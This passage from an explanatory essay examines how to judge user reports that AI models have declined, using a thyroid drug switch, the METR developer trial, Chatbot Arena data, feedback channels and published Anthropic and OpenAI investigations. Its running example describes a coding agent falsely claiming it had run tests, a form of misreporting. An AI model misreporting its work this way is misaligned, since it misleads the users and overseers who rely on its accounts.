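Before the launch, 204 healthy volunteers took both formulas at different times while researchers tracked the thyroxine in their blood for 72 hours. Average exposure to the hormone was 99.3% as high with the new formula as with the old (90% confidence interval 95.6% to 103.2%), according to *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum about such trials. European rules required the interval to lie between 90% and 111%, so the new formula passed easily.

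If half of all patients absorbed 20% more from a new tablet than from the old one and half absorbed 20% less, the average would stay the same, but every patient would be on the wrong dose. Concordet and colleagues therefore calculated the ratio of exposure from the new tablet to exposure from the old one for each volunteer. For 137 of the 204 volunteers (67%), the ratio fell outside the range of 0.90 to 1.11.

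Munafo, Krebs-Brown and colleagues (2019), all Merck employees, replied in *Comment on "Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations"* that noise alone could produce this figure. They pointed to the trial's correction for the thyroxine that healthy volunteers make themselves, which was about two-thirds of the total. Suppose a blood test shows 300 units, of which 200 are the volunteer's own. An error of 15 units is 5% of the total but 15% of the 100 units that came from the tablet. They simulated 10,000 people who responded identically to both formulas, with a 10% error in each blood measurement, and 66% still fell outside the range.

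In their *Comment on* the same article, Lechat, Ropers and colleagues (2019) put the variation in one person's exposure from dose to dose at 0.234 on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of exposures from two doses then varies by 0.234 × √2, or about 0.33, while the permitted range extends only about 0.105 either side of zero. About 75% of ratios should therefore fall outside that range even if nobody responds differently to the two formulas.

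These replies make the 67% weak evidence of individual differences, but they don't show that an average can rule out problems in a few patients. In *Authors' Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), Concordet and colleagues said they had only ever called the figure a "warning signal". They thought Merck should have run a trial in which everyone took each formula more than once, which could separate noise from individual differences. In *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019), they also denied that they had tried to explain the patients' symptoms. The size of the trial supports their general point about averages. If 1.43% of people have trouble with a new tablet, a trial of 204 will include about three of them, who will hardly affect the average.

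Lechat and colleagues suspected that the switch had changed some patients' doses. Because thyroxine decays in storage, manufacturers could release the old tablets with up to 110% of the stated dose, while the new tablets had to stay between 95% and 105% throughout their shelf life. Some patients' daily dose could therefore have changed by up to 10%, enough to affect the most sensitive patients. If so, these patients were right to blame the switch, even though the new tablets were more accurate. Lechat and colleagues had no data on individual patients' doses to confirm this.

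A patient can establish that she felt ill after changing tablets, but not whether the cause was a changed dose, her expectations or coincidence. Similarly, a user can establish that an AI model's answers seemed worse, but not why. Unchanged average test scores don't prove that the 1% of users who complain are imagining the problem.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Users can also be wrong about what happened when they compare it with something they never saw. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI does not find out how long it would have taken without it.

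Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this kind of judgement in a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

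| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result came from times the developers wrote down after each task, so their own records contradicted their impression of the same work. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

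Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing. Some said that using AI took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because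 they might have to do them without it.

For judging user reports, the gap between estimated and measured speed matters more than the speed itself. METR (2025) regarded "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust lesson than any claim that AI slows developers down. The size of the gap today is less clear. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. But the survey did not measure anyone's actual speed, and METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared estimates with measurements for the same people.

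The trial gives a reason to ask for records whenever a user's report, good or bad, rests on a comparison. It doesn't show that users complain too much, because the developers erred in AI's favour.

### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

A user who says a model has got worse is comparing its current answers with their memory of earlier ones. Chance, rising expectations, harder tasks and other people's complaints can all create that impression even if the model hasn't changed.

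#### Chance runs of bad answers

Suppose a model fails one task in ten at random, and a user gives it 20 tasks a day. The user will see two failures a day on average, but five or more on 4.3% of days. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one such day is 59%. Among 1,000 users like this, about 43 will see five or more failures on any given date. Those users are enough to fill a long forum thread with complaints, while the other 957 have no reason to post.

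A bad day is still some evidence of a change. If the failure rate had doubled to one in five, the chance of five or more failures in 20 tasks would be 37%, about 8.6 times as high as at the usual rate of one in ten. But if the rate doubles on only one day in 50, the probability that a particular bad day reflects a real change is about 15%. More tasks would help to settle it, because after a chance run the user should go back to about two failures in every 20 tasks, whereas after a real doubling the average would be four. A user who changes a setting after a chance run will see the same recovery and may well credit the setting.

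#### Rising expectations

Users may also judge the same answers more harshly as they get used to better ones, which could explain the complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for this effect in 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study uses only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

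Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across all the fixed pairs, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, however, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality *a* and *b* and has a minimum standard *r*. The voter rejects both answers if both are below *r*, and otherwise prefers the better one. If *r* rises, the voter rejects more pairs, but which answer is better doesn't change.

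Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out that the voters' questions had become harder instead, because the data include labels for each prompt's difficulty but not its text. But the trend was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. It also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, although the data identify voters only by network address, which several people may share.

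A developer can tell rising expectations from a real decline by mixing answers a user accepted months ago with new ones and asking the user to rate them all without saying which is which. If the old answers also score badly, the user's standard has risen. Complaints about a model known to be unchanged can also serve as a baseline. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other fixed models to correct for the general drift, the average model's trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

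#### Harder tasks

A user who succeeds with small jobs tends to hand over bigger ones, and then sees more failures. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes a related effect. The study compared a model trained on data typical of earlier prompts with one trained on data from the same period as the test prompts. The more months separated the earlier data from the test prompts, the more often the earlier model lost, as judged by GPT-4o. This shows that a fixed model can fall behind as people's requests change, but not that its answers to any given question get worse.

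Users can test whether a model has got worse or their tasks have got harder by saving some old tasks with their results and running them again later. If the model still does the old tasks as well as before, the new failures probably come from the new work. If it now fails tasks it used to complete reliably, harder tasks cannot be the reason for those failures.

#### Hearing others complain

A popular complaint can make people notice faults that were always there, as may have happened with the thyroid patients' aches. It also gives them a date and a cause to repeat, so 50 reports that all blame Tuesday's update may contain only one independent observation.

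Reports of a real fault should depend more on exposure to the fault than on publicity about it. They should be most common among people who used the affected version, setting or server, including people who never saw the complaint, and some should predate the complaint. In New Zealand, the reports followed the news coverage.

If both versions are still available, a blind comparison is even better. The user sees pairs of answers from the old and new versions in random order and says which is which. Someone guessing would get at least nine out of ten pairs right about 1% of the time. A user who does this has very probably detected a real difference, whatever prompted the suspicion, but the new answers could be different without being worse.

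## Collecting reports so that they can be checked

Checking a user's memory usually requires a record saved at the time, such as an old answer, a date or a list of settings. By the time a user suspects a change, they may already have closed the session that would show it. The channel through which a complaint arrives largely determines whether anyone can check it.

| Channel | What it captures | What it misses | Who tends to be left out |
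|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Quick reactions to single answers, in large numbers | Reasons, and faults the user discovers later | People who overlook the button or think it is only for voting |
| Feedback commands that attach the session | What the user and the model wrote, often with version and settings | Whatever happened outside the session | People whose work is confidential |
| Public issue trackers and forums | Detailed accounts that other users can test | Problems that are hard to describe or too private to post | Most occupations outside programming, and people who don't write English |
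| Recruited panels | Reports from people chosen for their background | Rare faults, and faults that need months of use | People who don't volunteer |
| Interviews | How someone works and reached a conclusion | How common the problem is | People with no time to spare |
| Scraped public posts | Complaints that nobody asked for | Usually the transcript, version and settings | People who don't post |

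### Rating buttons and attached sessions

In a joint project with eBay, described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Among the rest, the most common design was a thumbs up or down, often followed by a list of categories or a text box. Some categories, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", were hard to understand.

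Researchers asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems through a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to report an unhelpful answer. For a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some instead looked for a reporting option in a menu or a link to customer support. A developer who counts only thumbs-down ratings may therefore undercount the most serious problems. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs down applied to one answer or to the whole feature.

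Users who do say what is wrong often say very little, partly because of the interface. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contain any feedback to the model, some of it as short as "wrong". They also built a version of the chat interface with six aids to giving feedback, and 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did in ordinary ChatGPT.

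Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About three-quarters had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write one. These shares are probably too high for users in general, because the researchers recruited on AI forums and screened some respondents by asking whether they gave feedback. Over three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. Among the 78 who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

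Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with the reply. A written comment often lacks a detail that the developer needs, and the developer has to reply to ask for it, though no company can answer every thumbs down.

A feedback command that attaches the session, like the one OpenAI redesigned for Codex, supplies many of those details at once and also raises a question of privacy. Most of the eBay users thought sending the session would help, but one disliked it because it was unclear how far back the record went. Only two mentioned that the company might add other data, such as their location or purchase history. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what data they would send, and some sent the vote before showing any notice.

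Coding sessions can be even more sensitive. The session in which the agent failed to fix the invoices could include the names and debts of 40 customers, who have not agreed to share anything. A good command would show the user exactly what it will send and let them replace private details with labels such as "customer A", because an investigator needs to know where the user changed the text. Some lawyers, doctors and programmers still won't be able to send sessions, so a developer that relies on this channel will learn less about their work.

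### Issue trackers, forums and scraped posts

Users report software faults on public issue trackers, where other users and the developer can reply. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which had 26,675 issues in total. Of these, 6,051 were closed and labelled as bugs. Two researchers independently read these bug reports and removed duplicates, tests, reports about obsolete software, and reports caused by the user's own mistakes, which left 3,864 (64%).

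About two-thirds of the remaining bugs stopped a core function from working properly. The most common root causes were faults in the harness, either configuration errors or errors in how the tool connected to other software. Zhang and colleagues generally did not count a wrong answer from the model as a bug unless it happened consistently, and they say users rarely reported such answers. Trackers therefore suit faults that anyone can reproduce, such as a command that crashes. A drop in answer quality is harder to file because no single bad answer proves it.

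Removing duplicate reports makes sense for a list of distinct bugs, but it discards evidence of how many people each bug affected. A developer should instead link duplicates to the first report and keep the date and version from each. If fifty people report the same crash in different versions, their reports narrow down its cause.

Trackers for coding tools mostly attract programmers, and a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft letters is unlikely to open an issue on one. A developer that reads only English forums will also hear little from the many people who mainly use another language. The research has the same gap, since Frik and colleagues inspected only products available in English.

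Scraping, or collecting public posts automatically, can reach more languages and occupations, and researchers have used it to monitor X for reports of deceptive AI. They can also search for similar posts written before a complaint went viral, whose writers could not have been copying it. But posts seldom include a full transcript, and many users never post. About 80% of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey did not report sharing feedback on ChatGPT anywhere outside its interface. Among those who did, 42% mainly used X, 18% Facebook and 17% Reddit.

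People who post a screenshot in public have not necessarily agreed to appear in a dataset. Contacting them before quoting a post is considerate and gives the best chance of getting the rest of the transcript.

### Panels, interviews and people who have left

Every channel described so far depends on users submitting reports on their own initiative. With a recruited panel, the developer or researcher chooses whom to ask and can include people who would never file a report.

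A survey is the easiest way to collect user reports, but the answers are usually too general to check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) collected 170 answers about what frustrated users of AI assistants and 159 about features they wanted. The top frustrations were hallucination, where a model produces plausible falsehoods, and censorship, where it refuses legitimate requests. A developer could use these answers to decide what to investigate, but would need more detail than the word "hallucination" to reproduce a fault.

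An interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Wynne's interviewers learned why the Cumbrian farmers doubted the isotope evidence only by letting them talk. In an interview about an AI model, the user can open the session and point to the moment when something went wrong, so the account depends less on memory. Interviews are too slow for measuring how common a problem is. Frik and colleagues spent about an hour with each of their 13 participants.

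Panels and interviews can also include people who have stopped using the product, whom the other channels mostly miss. Leaving them out can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose 80 of a tool's 100 users are satisfied. After a bad update, only 60 are satisfied, and 30 of the 40 dissatisfied users leave. The satisfaction rate then rises from 80% to about 86%, because 60 of the remaining 70 users are satisfied. The developer can learn why users left by phoning some of those 30.

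### Users as auditors

Researchers began studying how users investigate software together before chatbots were common. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where users detect, try to understand and test a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. One of their cases began when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only him. Other users tested the cropping with their own pictures and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter had tested the system for bias before deploying it, but had not anticipated how people would use it.

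Shen and colleagues compared this case with three others. In one, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was biased against firms that did not advertise with it. In each case, users noticed a problem, drew attention to it, and proposed and tested explanations. Ideally, the company would then fix the fault. But these were well-known cases, so they cannot show how often users who investigate a system find nothing or reach the wrong conclusion.

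Cropping was also unusually easy to check, because anyone could upload the same picture and see how it was cropped. Chatbot behaviour is harder to check, since two people who send the same prompt may get different answers by chance or because their settings or earlier conversations differ.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked each of 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in Google Images while thinking aloud. Participants then kept a 14-day diary of examples from any system they used, and later discussed some of these in groups. They submitted 160 reports with evidence, covering gender, race, age, disability, religion and other subjects. Their own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found.

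A panel is therefore likely to overlook problems that none of its members has experienced. DeVos and colleagues tried hard to recruit a varied group, but even after inviting every man who applied, they had half as many men as women. Nobody who described themselves as "very conservative" applied.

The study paid $5 per diary report, up to $30 per person, so the 23 participants could be paid for at most 138 reports. They submitted at least 22 reports without pay. This suggests commitment, but a company could come to rely on this unpaid work.

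### What industry staff could use

WeAudit is a website where users look for harmful behaviour in an image-generating model. It shows the results of two prompts side by side, along with examples of earlier findings and the subjects other users have covered. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025, *WeAudit*) designed the site after talking to 11 users and 7 industry developers of generative AI. They then had 45 university students use it to test the image model Stable Diffusion.

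The students wrote 164 reports, and 74% of these compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Students who viewed more examples of earlier findings reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on what they had seen. A developer who illustrates a report form with a known fault should expect more reports of that fault.

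Ten industry practitioners reviewed the results. All of them thought the reports gave them something to act on, and they named several features that helped:

- Users explained why they found an image harmful, and to whom, which a simple preference does not reveal.
- Users could tick a box to say that a report concerned their own identity. One practitioner said this would give it more weight without the need to collect demographic data.
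- In the discussion forum, expressions of surprise helped staff decide what to fix first, and disagreements showed why people judged the same image differently.

The practitioners also wanted users to rate how severe each harm was, and wanted tools for analysing large numbers of reports. But they were judging reports on a model outside their own work and predicting how they could use them. The study did not follow any report through to a fix. Deng and colleagues also suspect that the practitioners' interest in surprising harms partly reflected a wish to avoid bad publicity, which could delay work on less surprising ones.

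As a further check, 84 online workers read the reports. On average, about 80% said they could understand why the reporter found the behaviour harmful. In a few cases the researchers understood a report but most of the workers did not, perhaps because few of them belonged to the same minority as the reporter. Filtering reports by majority vote could therefore discard the ones that a varied panel was meant to provide.

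Even when people agree that a report makes sense, the model may not regularly behave that way. If a model drew men and women equally often, six pictures of a profession would all show the same sex 1 time in 32. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, or roughly 800 in all, so chance alone could have produced about 25 such results. A developer would have to generate many more pictures before concluding that the model was biased.

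Those five sets of prompts also take work that doesn't show in the finished report. Some students explored a lot and reported little, but the practitioners found their reports especially valuable. Paying per report would have undervalued these students, but one practitioner worried that paying for time would attract people who only pretended to explore. A fixed fee for each session, with a bonus for confirmed findings, might reduce both problems.

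### Standard reports and legal protection

Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report security holes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed adapting these procedures to AI and extending them beyond security. In March 2025, 34 researchers from computing, law and other fields published a more detailed plan, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

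One part of the plan was a standard report listing the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. For faults in a model's output, the report should also include how often the fault appears for relevant prompts. Another part was a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

The third part was a legal "safe harbour", in which a developer would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken its published rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes rules of this kind, such as doing no harm to users and protecting privacy. Without such a promise, ordinary terms of service can deter careful work. Some forbid "automatic data collection", which might cover writing a short program to send the same prompt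 100 times, even though that is the best way to find out how often a fault occurs.

The standard report has made the most progress. In *FLARE-AI* (June 2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One asked for 7 pieces of information and another for 53. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a fault they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user had reached the model through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Of these details, most forms specifically asked only for the model's name.

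Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built their own reporting system, called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows people only the questions that apply to their case. An early question is whether the report involves sexual images of children. If it does, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal.

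FLARE-AI can send a report to many organisations at once, but it does not store reports, so it is not the central body described in the 2025 plan. It was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Legal protection for researchers depends on the developers, and Longpre and colleagues say researchers still need it.

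FLARE-AI should help most with flaws that affect several companies' models, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many of them. Someone who thinks a coding model got worse on Tuesday mainly needs to give one developer enough detail to test the claim.

The kinds of events a form accepts also matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, although it notes that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. Including near misses makes sense for user reports, because the agent would have behaved just as badly if the programmer had caught its false claim about the tests before sending any invoices.

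### A model report form

The following form is filled in for the same programmer, with invented details.

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Names and version numbers of the model and the coding tool, used in a terminal | The developer can change the model and the harness separately |
| Date and time | 12 November, 14:10, London time | The developer can compare it with updates and server faults, some of which last only an hour |
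| Settings | High reasoning effort, memory on, session open since morning and idle over lunch | Some faults appear only with certain settings or in long sessions |
| Full transcript | Attached, including the commands the agent ran, with customers' names replaced by labels | An extract may leave out the instruction that explains the behaviour |
| Expected behaviour | Run the tests, or say that it had not run them | Others can see what the objection is and whether the expectation was fair |
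| Number of repeats | 10 further attempts, 3 with the same false claim | It gives a first estimate of how often the fault occurs |
| Earlier session for comparison | A similar task on 28 October, when the agent ran the tests | A claim that the model has got worse needs a record of how it behaved before |

The user should not count the original failure among the repeats, because it was the reason for running them. Even then, ten repeats give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Three failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Ten repeats without a failure don't rule out a fault either, since a fault that occurs one time in five will fail to appear in ten attempts about 11% of the time. Repeats should also copy the original conditions, such as a session left idle over lunch.

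If a user picks the best result they can remember as the earlier session, almost any model will seem to have declined. The most recent similar task from before the suspected change is a fairer choice, whether it went well or badly. Someone reporting a deception can leave this field blank, because one transcript may be enough to show that the agent never ran the tests.

The form could have an optional box for the suspected cause, separate from the description. Another optional box could ask for the damage done, which would help the developer decide what to investigate first.

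Few people will fill in seven fields by hand. A feedback command can supply the version, date, settings and transcript, so the user only has to describe the expected behaviour and, if they have time, add repeats and an earlier session. All of Frik and colleagues' participants preferred to have the tool take a screenshot automatically, and several said they would be less likely to send one if they had to go back and find the problem themselves.

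A user who has run ten repeats has done some of the developer's testing, so the developer should tell them whether it reproduced the behaviour and, if so, what it changed. The user can then try the same task again and report whether the fix worked. Anonymous reporters can do this too if the system gives them a private link for exchanging messages.

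## Three investigations of reported drops in quality

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of three investigations that began when users complained that a product had got worse. Readers can compare what users suspected with what engineers later found in the servers and code. These are the companies' own accounts, so outsiders can check only some of the details, though both companies admitted mistakes they could have kept quiet.

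### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain about Claude's answers. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It started an investigation in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent, and found three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic described them in a public postmortem.

The oldest bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code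 users had at least one message misrouted.

Because the routing was sticky, the fault affected fewer people. If every request had carried an independent 0.8% risk, about 98% of people who sent 500 requests would have met the fault at least once. The actual figure of 30% is much lower, although some of the other 70% may have used Claude Code very little or chosen a different model. The figure also doesn't measure how badly users were affected, since it counts someone who had one misrouted message the same as someone who had poor responses all week.

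On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its Google chips. The setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The last bug, also from 25 or 26 August, was the hardest to find. A model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each candidate and then picking one at random, weighted by probability. To save time, Anthropic's software on the Google chips used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. For example, a model might give "Paris" a 95% probability as the next word after "The capital of France is". If the method misses "Paris", the model has to choose from the candidates that shared the other 5%.

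Engineers had seen the most probable token disappear in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. Whether the fault appeared depended on what the chip had calculated just before and on whether debugging tools were running, so a user could send the same prompt twice and get one good answer and one bad one.

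#### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a task may not change the final result. Another was that misrouting 0.8% of requests could lower a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer changed from right to wrong. A test also has to run on the live system to catch a routing error, and Anthropic later promised to run its quality evaluations there continuously.

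Anthropic's privacy rules made complaints harder to follow up because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. A complaint on Reddit therefore gave the engineers very little to examine.

The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which together looked like random variation. Nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change.

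#### What users contributed

Anthropic fixed the routing on its main servers on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. On 9 September, it said in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that it had fixed two bugs that had worsened some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. It gave dates but did not explain either bug, and said it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. It did not mention the stray characters, which had affected Opus 4.1 and which it had fixed a week earlier. Anthropic explained the Opus 4.1 problems in its full postmortem on 17 September.

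The company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. For example, engineers first saw the disappearing tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, then reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user complaints that fitted the same bug. They also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they could not reproduce the bug on that model.

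Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A user who blamed server load in late August would have been nearly right about where the fault was, because a change in how Anthropic distributed load made the routing error much worse. But they would have been wrong to think Anthropic had lowered quality on purpose.

### Codex in September and October 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on 15 September 2025, and around then more people began to complain that Codex was doing worse work. The Codex team saw no sign of this in its own use of the product or in its main statistics. But in October it decided that it did not understand the complaints well enough, and put some of its best engineers on them full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large cause, and attributed the complaints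 to several small faults and to gradual changes in how people used Codex.

The engineers first made complaints easier to trace. The new version of the `/feedback` command let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. More importantly, it let engineers trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model, so they could see whether complaints clustered on one group of machines. With this command and new internal tools, they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

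The team also reduced the number of possible causes by removing over 60 feature flags, and it planned to remove 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, often for only some users. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 possible versions of a product, so two users may not be running the same one. The team also moved all of OpenAI's employees to the setup that customers had, because staff on a different setup could not have encountered the faults customers had.

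#### The small causes

To look for bad hardware, the team trained statistical models to predict from hour to hour whether users would keep using Codex. The models' inputs included the software version, the time of day, the user's plan and the machines that handled the request. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the statistical models provided some support for this result, so OpenAI stopped using those machines. The evaluations are the better evidence, because people also stop using Codex for reasons unrelated to its quality. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference.

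Many complaints concerned compaction. When a conversation nearly reaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex has the model write a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. Each summary loses some detail, and a later one may summarise an earlier summary. More sessions used compaction over time, and evaluations confirmed that Codex performed worse the more often a session was compacted. OpenAI changed how repeated summaries worked and added a warning about long conversations.

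Users also said that tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. But in a few of the sessions that users had submitted, the engineers saw the model retry a command repeatedly, allowing it more time on each attempt. A task could therefore take longer even though every response came faster, so the users' reports and OpenAI's average were both correct.

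One complaint was that Codex switched languages in the middle of a sentence. An answer about code for creating demonstration data began in English and ended in Korean. The team traced this to a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A single screenshot was enough to show that something was wrong, whereas hardly any test would have been large enough to detect such a rare bug.

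The engineers also ruled out several possible causes. They found two extra line breaks in the text describing the model's tools, but concluded that these made no difference. Turning on web search did not make results worse, and neither did two months of changes to the prompts. However, users were connecting more outside tools to Codex over time, and simple setups did better in evaluations. Some of the decline may therefore have come from how users' own projects had grown.

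The report appeared on 31 October, 46 days after the launch of GPT-5-Codex. It does not specify how much each fault contributed, so readers cannot tell whether the small causes add up to the decline people experienced.

#### A fault the investigation missed

In January 2026, a programmer who goes by johnzfitch reported another fault, which had been in Codex throughout the investigation. Codex often starts other programs on the user's computer, for example to run a calculation or test code. Some of these programs rely on settings called environment variables to find shared libraries. Codex deleted several of these variables as it started up, without warning and before most of its logging had begun. Programs that could not find their fast mathematical library switched to a slow one, and some stopped using the graphics processor.

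*Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) dates the first affected release to 1 October 2025. It reports a test calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, about 11 times as fast. It also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics processors but gives no individual measurements for them.

OpenAI has confirmed the main points. The *Codex changelog* (2026) entry for version 0.80.0 states that the missing variables had made some programs more than ten times slower, and in it OpenAI thanks johnzfitch for a "detailed investigation and write-up". OpenAI's notes on the fix also cite a report of the problem from another user. According to the notes, OpenAI had started deleting the variables as a general security precaution, not because of a known threat.

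| What johnzfitch says | What OpenAI's records support |
|---|---|
| Codex deleted variables that other programs needed | Confirmed |
| Some programs ran about 11 times slower | Confirmed as "10x+" |
| Some graphics work ran 100 to 300 times slower | Not mentioned |
| johnzfitch traced the fault | Confirmed |
| The fault lay behind "Codex feels slow" complaints | Not mentioned |

The fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, which began about two weeks before the first affected release, and it would not have affected people whose programs did not use those variables. But it may explain some later complaints about slowness, and it shows a weakness in the October investigation. The Codex team had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards and noticed no decline when the fault appeared in version 0.43. Their tests presumably did not depend on the missing variables. OpenAI released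 the fix about 100 days after the fault first reached users.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Fortune (2026) reported that they found it worse at following instructions and more likely to take inappropriate shortcuts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then said that it had made some changes to benefit users and had listed them in its public record of updates. Some users said the company had "gaslit" them. Anthropic later wrote that it had been investigating since early March, but customers who were told to change their settings would not have known that.

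The best-known complaint appeared on 2 April on GitHub, which hosts Claude Code's public issue tracker. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The GitHub account that posted it belonged to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo had linked to the account from LinkedIn three weeks earlier.

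#### Who wrote the analysis

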